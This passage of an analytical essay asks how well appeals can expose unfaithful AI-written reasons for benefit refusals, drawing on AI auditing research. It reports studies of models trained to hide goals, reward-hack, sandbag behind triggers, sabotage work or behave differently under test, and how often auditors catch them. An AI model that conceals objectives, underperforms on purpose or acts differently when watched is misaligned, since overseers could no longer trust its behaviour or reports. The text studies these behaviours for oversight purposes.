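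Hidden causes therefore rarely turned up in this group. None of the five Chinook rulings identified one, and neither did *Horvath*. The only example is Arkansas, where the cause was faulty code in a formula rather than a language model's unstated reason. If the six Canadian rulings were a random sample, and the judges had always looked for hidden causes and never missed one, finding none would still be compatible with a true rate as high as 39%. They weren't a random sample, and the judges mostly didn't look. In *Mehrara*, the applicant's lawyers did look, but the department had already deleted the working notes.

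## Experiments in which the true reason is known

The lawyers in *Mehrara* looked for a hidden cause and found none. They may have missed one, or there may have been none to find, and researchers can't tell which from real appeals. To measure how well a contest exposes unfaithful rationales, they need its detection rate (the share of unfaithful rationales it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of faithful ones it flags). They can't calculate either without knowing what really caused each decision.

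AI safety researchers avoid this problem by creating the cause themselves. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and investigators who don't know what it is try to identify it.

### A hidden goal and four teams

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They took a model with a reward-hacking objective, meaning that it aimed to score well in ways that defeat the purpose of the task, and trained it to conceal that objective. Three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026).

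Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. The teams couldn't play again for a better estimate, because by then they knew the answer. So Anthropic built AI agents that could play the same game many times from the same starting point. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal workings found the goal in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. These rates may be too high, because the researchers had used this game while developing the agent.

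The training-data search and the tools that read the model's internals mattered most, but few appellants could get either. In the UnitedHealth case, for example, the court let the company withhold nH Predict's data and source code.

### Conversation and better tools

AuditBench is a larger test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training some models on example conversations and others on invented documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. An investigating agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt and succeeded if any was right.

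| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model makes the target continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| A second model makes the target write many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| A second model writes the first words of many of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries from a standard automated audit | 30.9% |
| Changes to the target's internal activations, meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

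The three best tools work without looking inside the model, but somebody has to be able to run it outside its usual question-and-answer format, which a chat window doesn't allow. The tools also depended on the second model to generate the prompts. When the agent had to apply the same three techniques by itself, it succeeded about 35% of the time, no better than with chat alone. It never used raw text in two-thirds of the attempts in which it could have. An appellant who wins broad access to a department's model may similarly gain little without an expert who knows what to try.

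Tools that read or altered a model's internals raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but made the agent slightly worse on models with the stronger training against confession. Such tools were important in the 2025 game, but the two tests used different models, and AuditBench didn't offer a search of the training data. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest.

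One planted behaviour resembles discrimination against a group of applicants. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat, where it had no reason to claim to work for Anthropic. When the agent had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the invented users kept mentioning Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions of the model. An expert could similarly have a benefits model trained on past claims write imaginary ones, then look for details that recur.

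Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often had good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it. In one case, the agent read descriptions of a model that grew more enthusiastic as conversations went on, and mistook this for sycophancy. The researchers argue that the right hypothesis is easy to check but hard to think of among so many possibilities. An appellant has an advantage because she wants to explain a single refusal and can start with the facts in her own file. But she has to make a specific accusation, and a tribunal wouldn't let her make ten and win if one was right.

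### False accusations

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often an investigator would accuse an ordinary model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models to measure this. The researchers, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, wanted to know whether testers could detect sandbagging, which means concealing what a model can do.

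One team prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. One of these two, Cedar, imitated the answers of a much smaller model, including its mistakes. The other, Oak, did badly only on hacking exercises, and only when the list of available tools had its usual four-space indentation. The remaining three models were harmless, but the team had trained two of them to have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching between Greek, Chinese and Arabic.

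A second team spent 160 person-hours examining the models without knowing which were which. It flagged Oak and all three harmless models, and wrote that Cedar was the only model it would confidently deploy. The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer made its scores jump, which exposed it, but the team now missed Oak and still suspected two of the harmless models.

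In both rounds, the team's accusations were less accurate than random ones would have been. Two of the five models (40%) were sandbagging, but only one of the four models the team flagged in the first round was (25%), and one of the three in the second (33%). As Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, five models are far too few to estimate either rate. Catching one of the two sandbagging models is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 1% to 99%.

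Much of the confusion came from odd habits that looked suspicious but were unrelated to sandbagging. Boilerplate in a refusal letter could mislead a tribunal in the same way.

A later game went much better for the auditor. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data, and added two harmless versions. One researcher sorted all five correctly within two hours, using about 2,100 transcripts from an automated auditor. The saboteurs were easier to catch because nobody had trained them to hide what they did.

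The automated auditor working alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. It usually scored the incriminating transcripts correctly, but its summary and averages hid them. The researcher found them by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. Average results for a department's system could likewise hide a small number of files in which an irrelevant fact decided the claim.

An investigator who expects to find something may also accuse almost any model. In the 2026 study *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, a blind auditor read a model's answers and either described a hidden quirk or concluded that there was none. One of the models was an ordinary Llama model with no planted quirk. After reading 50 of its answers to a direct question, the auditor concluded in only 8% of trials that the model had no quirk. With two other prompts, it did so in 49% and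 53%. Its typical mistake was to attribute to the model a vague goal that would fit most chatbots, such as maximising user engagement. An appellant's expert who reports that a system "favours cautious outcomes" may be making a similar mistake.

### How far the games resemble an appeal

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, whereas a flaw that arises by accident may be more diffuse. Taylor and colleagues raise the possibility that their own models were harder to detect than natural sandbaggers. A model that sandbags because of its own reasoning might write some of that reasoning down, but theirs had learned to underperform directly and had no reasoning to reveal. It is therefore unclear whether success rates in these games overestimate or underestimate success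 on real refusals.

The investigators were also specialists. The sandbagging team had three or four people and the equivalent of one person's full-time work for a month for the first round alone, whereas a benefits claimant may have an adviser for an afternoon. But a tribunal can make the other side account for its system, which no one can do in the games.

A harder problem is that a model may behave differently when it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of new models, several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. That report is about AI agents, but it treats understanding an incident afterwards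 as part of oversight, and an appeal has much the same purpose after a refusal.

Telling a model that it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line at the start of the prompt telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The experiment used only one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

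In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared six models' behaviour in safety tests with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models simply behaved better when observed. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved the model's success rate in opposite directions.

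If refusal systems respond in the same way, a lawyer who tells a model that the tribunal is investigating discrimination by nationality may change the behaviour she wants to examine. This is a bigger problem for questioning than for reruns, because the questions reveal what the hearing is about. A rerun can use the original prompt and file with one fact changed, so the model receives almost the same text as in ordinary use. The department could also mix the altered files into its normal queue. As a check, the expert could compare how often the system refuses unchanged files in the tests and in daily work. A simple scoring system does not have this problem, because it applies the same weights whether or not it is being tested.

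### A hearing with known causes

A limited search found no experiment that runs an appeal-style hearing on AI-written reasons where the researchers know the true reasons for the decision. Two theoretical papers from 2026 address related questions. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* defines contestability as providing information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. A letter giving unfaithful reasons could meet this definition if, for example, it contained an obvious factual error. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* gives conditions under which a difference between two very similar cases proves that the system has decided some nearby case wrongly. Such proof would help an appellant challenge the result, but it wouldn't show whether the letter gave the real reason.

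Part of the design already exists in research on AI-written science. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an experiment in which machine-learning researchers look for errors in an AI-generated paper, some with the help of an audit agent. In a separate automated test, one company's models plant false claims and another's look for them. The test keeps the auditor the same and varies the record of how the research was done. A hearing experiment could likewise plant the causes, vary what the appellant can see and separate the people who plant the causes from those who judge.

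Suppose researchers build two versions of a benefits model. The rules require a claim to arrive within 30 days of a move and contain nothing about whether somebody helped the claimant fill in the form. Model A refuses claims only for being late, and Model B refuses them only when the claimant had help. Both models refuse a claimant who was late and had help, so the researchers can send her the same letter each time, citing lateness. The letter is faithful only if it comes from Model A. The refusal is correct under the rules in both cases, so a judge can't identify the unfaithful letter by looking for a wrong decision.

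Before any hearing, the researchers would rerun each file to confirm the cause. Changing only the date should reverse A's refusal but not B's, and removing only the help should reverse B's but not A's. They should use several irrelevant factors, some obvious, such as nationality, and others less so, or participants would soon learn to look for help with the form. The faithful models also need a few harmless oddities, like those in the sandbagging game. In some versions, the researchers could introduce the irrelevant factor less directly, by training a model on past decisions in which staff had refused claimants who had help more often than those who did not. They would still have to rerun files to confirm that the model had picked it up.

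They would then assign cases at random to four kinds of hearing.

1. **Written appeal.** The appellant's side has the letter and her file.
2. **Questioning.** It can also question copies of the model that have the original file and letter.
3. **Reruns.** Instead of asking questions, it can choose 20 changes to the file and see the results.
4. **Full access.** It can do all of this, and it has the model's instructions, logs, training data and internals.

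The judge would decide separately whether the refusal was correct and whether the stated reason produced it. Only the second judgment would count towards the detection and false-alarm rates.

In the written appeals, the letter and file are identical for A and B, so the parties cannot tell the models apart. The detection rate must therefore equal the false-alarm rate, apart from chance, and both measure how suspicious judges are to begin with. If judges flag 30% of the letters from each model, a flag does not help identify which model made the decision. A second batch, in which each model writes its own letter, would show whether the wording helps judges distinguish them.

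The experiment should also test whether having opposing advocates helps the judge. Two advocates would argue in half of the hearings, and a neutral expert with the same access would report to the judge in the other half. The debate experiments suggest that the expert could do about as well as the advocates.

A study of this kind would be expensive. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 40% from one of 60% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 97 unfaithful letters in each group. Each group also needs as many faithful letters to measure false alarms, so four groups would require nearly 800 hearings. Comparing advocates with experts at the same precision would double that. AI judges could make a pilot cheaper, but the results might not carry over to tribunal members.

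### What a flag would be worth

Even with good estimates of both rates, a tribunal would need a third number to interpret a flag, namely the share of all the letters before it that are unfaithful. Call this base rate *b*, the detection rate *d* and the false-alarm rate *f*. The chance that a flagged rationale is unfaithful is then

P(U | flag) = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

Suppose 10% of rationales are unfaithful, and a contest flags 80% of those and 15% of the faithful ones. Out of 1,000 rationales, it would flag 80 of the 100 unfaithful ones and 135 of the 900 faithful ones. Only 80 of the 215 flagged rationales, or 37%, would be unfaithful, so most accusations would be wrong. The absence of a flag would be much more reliable, since only 20 of the 785 unflagged rationales, or about 2.5%, would be unfaithful.

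This table keeps the detection rate at 80% and varies the other two numbers. The last column uses the blind auditor's false-alarm rate with the most favourable of its three prompts.

| Share of letters that are unfaithful | 5% false alarms | 15% false alarms | 47% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 37% | 16% |
| 40% | 91% | 78% | 53% |

Nobody knows the base rate for real refusals, and it will differ between offices. It may be higher among letters that people contest on this ground, if they contest them because something in the letter looked wrong.

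A second test can make up for a low base rate. With 80% detection and 15% false alarms, a flag multiplies the odds that a rationale is unfaithful by 0.80/0.15, or about 5.3. If 10% of letters are unfaithful, the odds start at 1 to 9, and two independent flags raise them to about 3.2 to 1, a probability of 76%. A tribunal could therefore order reruns when a model gives contradictory answers, and wait for the results before finding the letter unfaithful. But if the same expert designs both tests around the same mistaken suspicion, the tests aren't independent, and the second flag adds less than calculated here.
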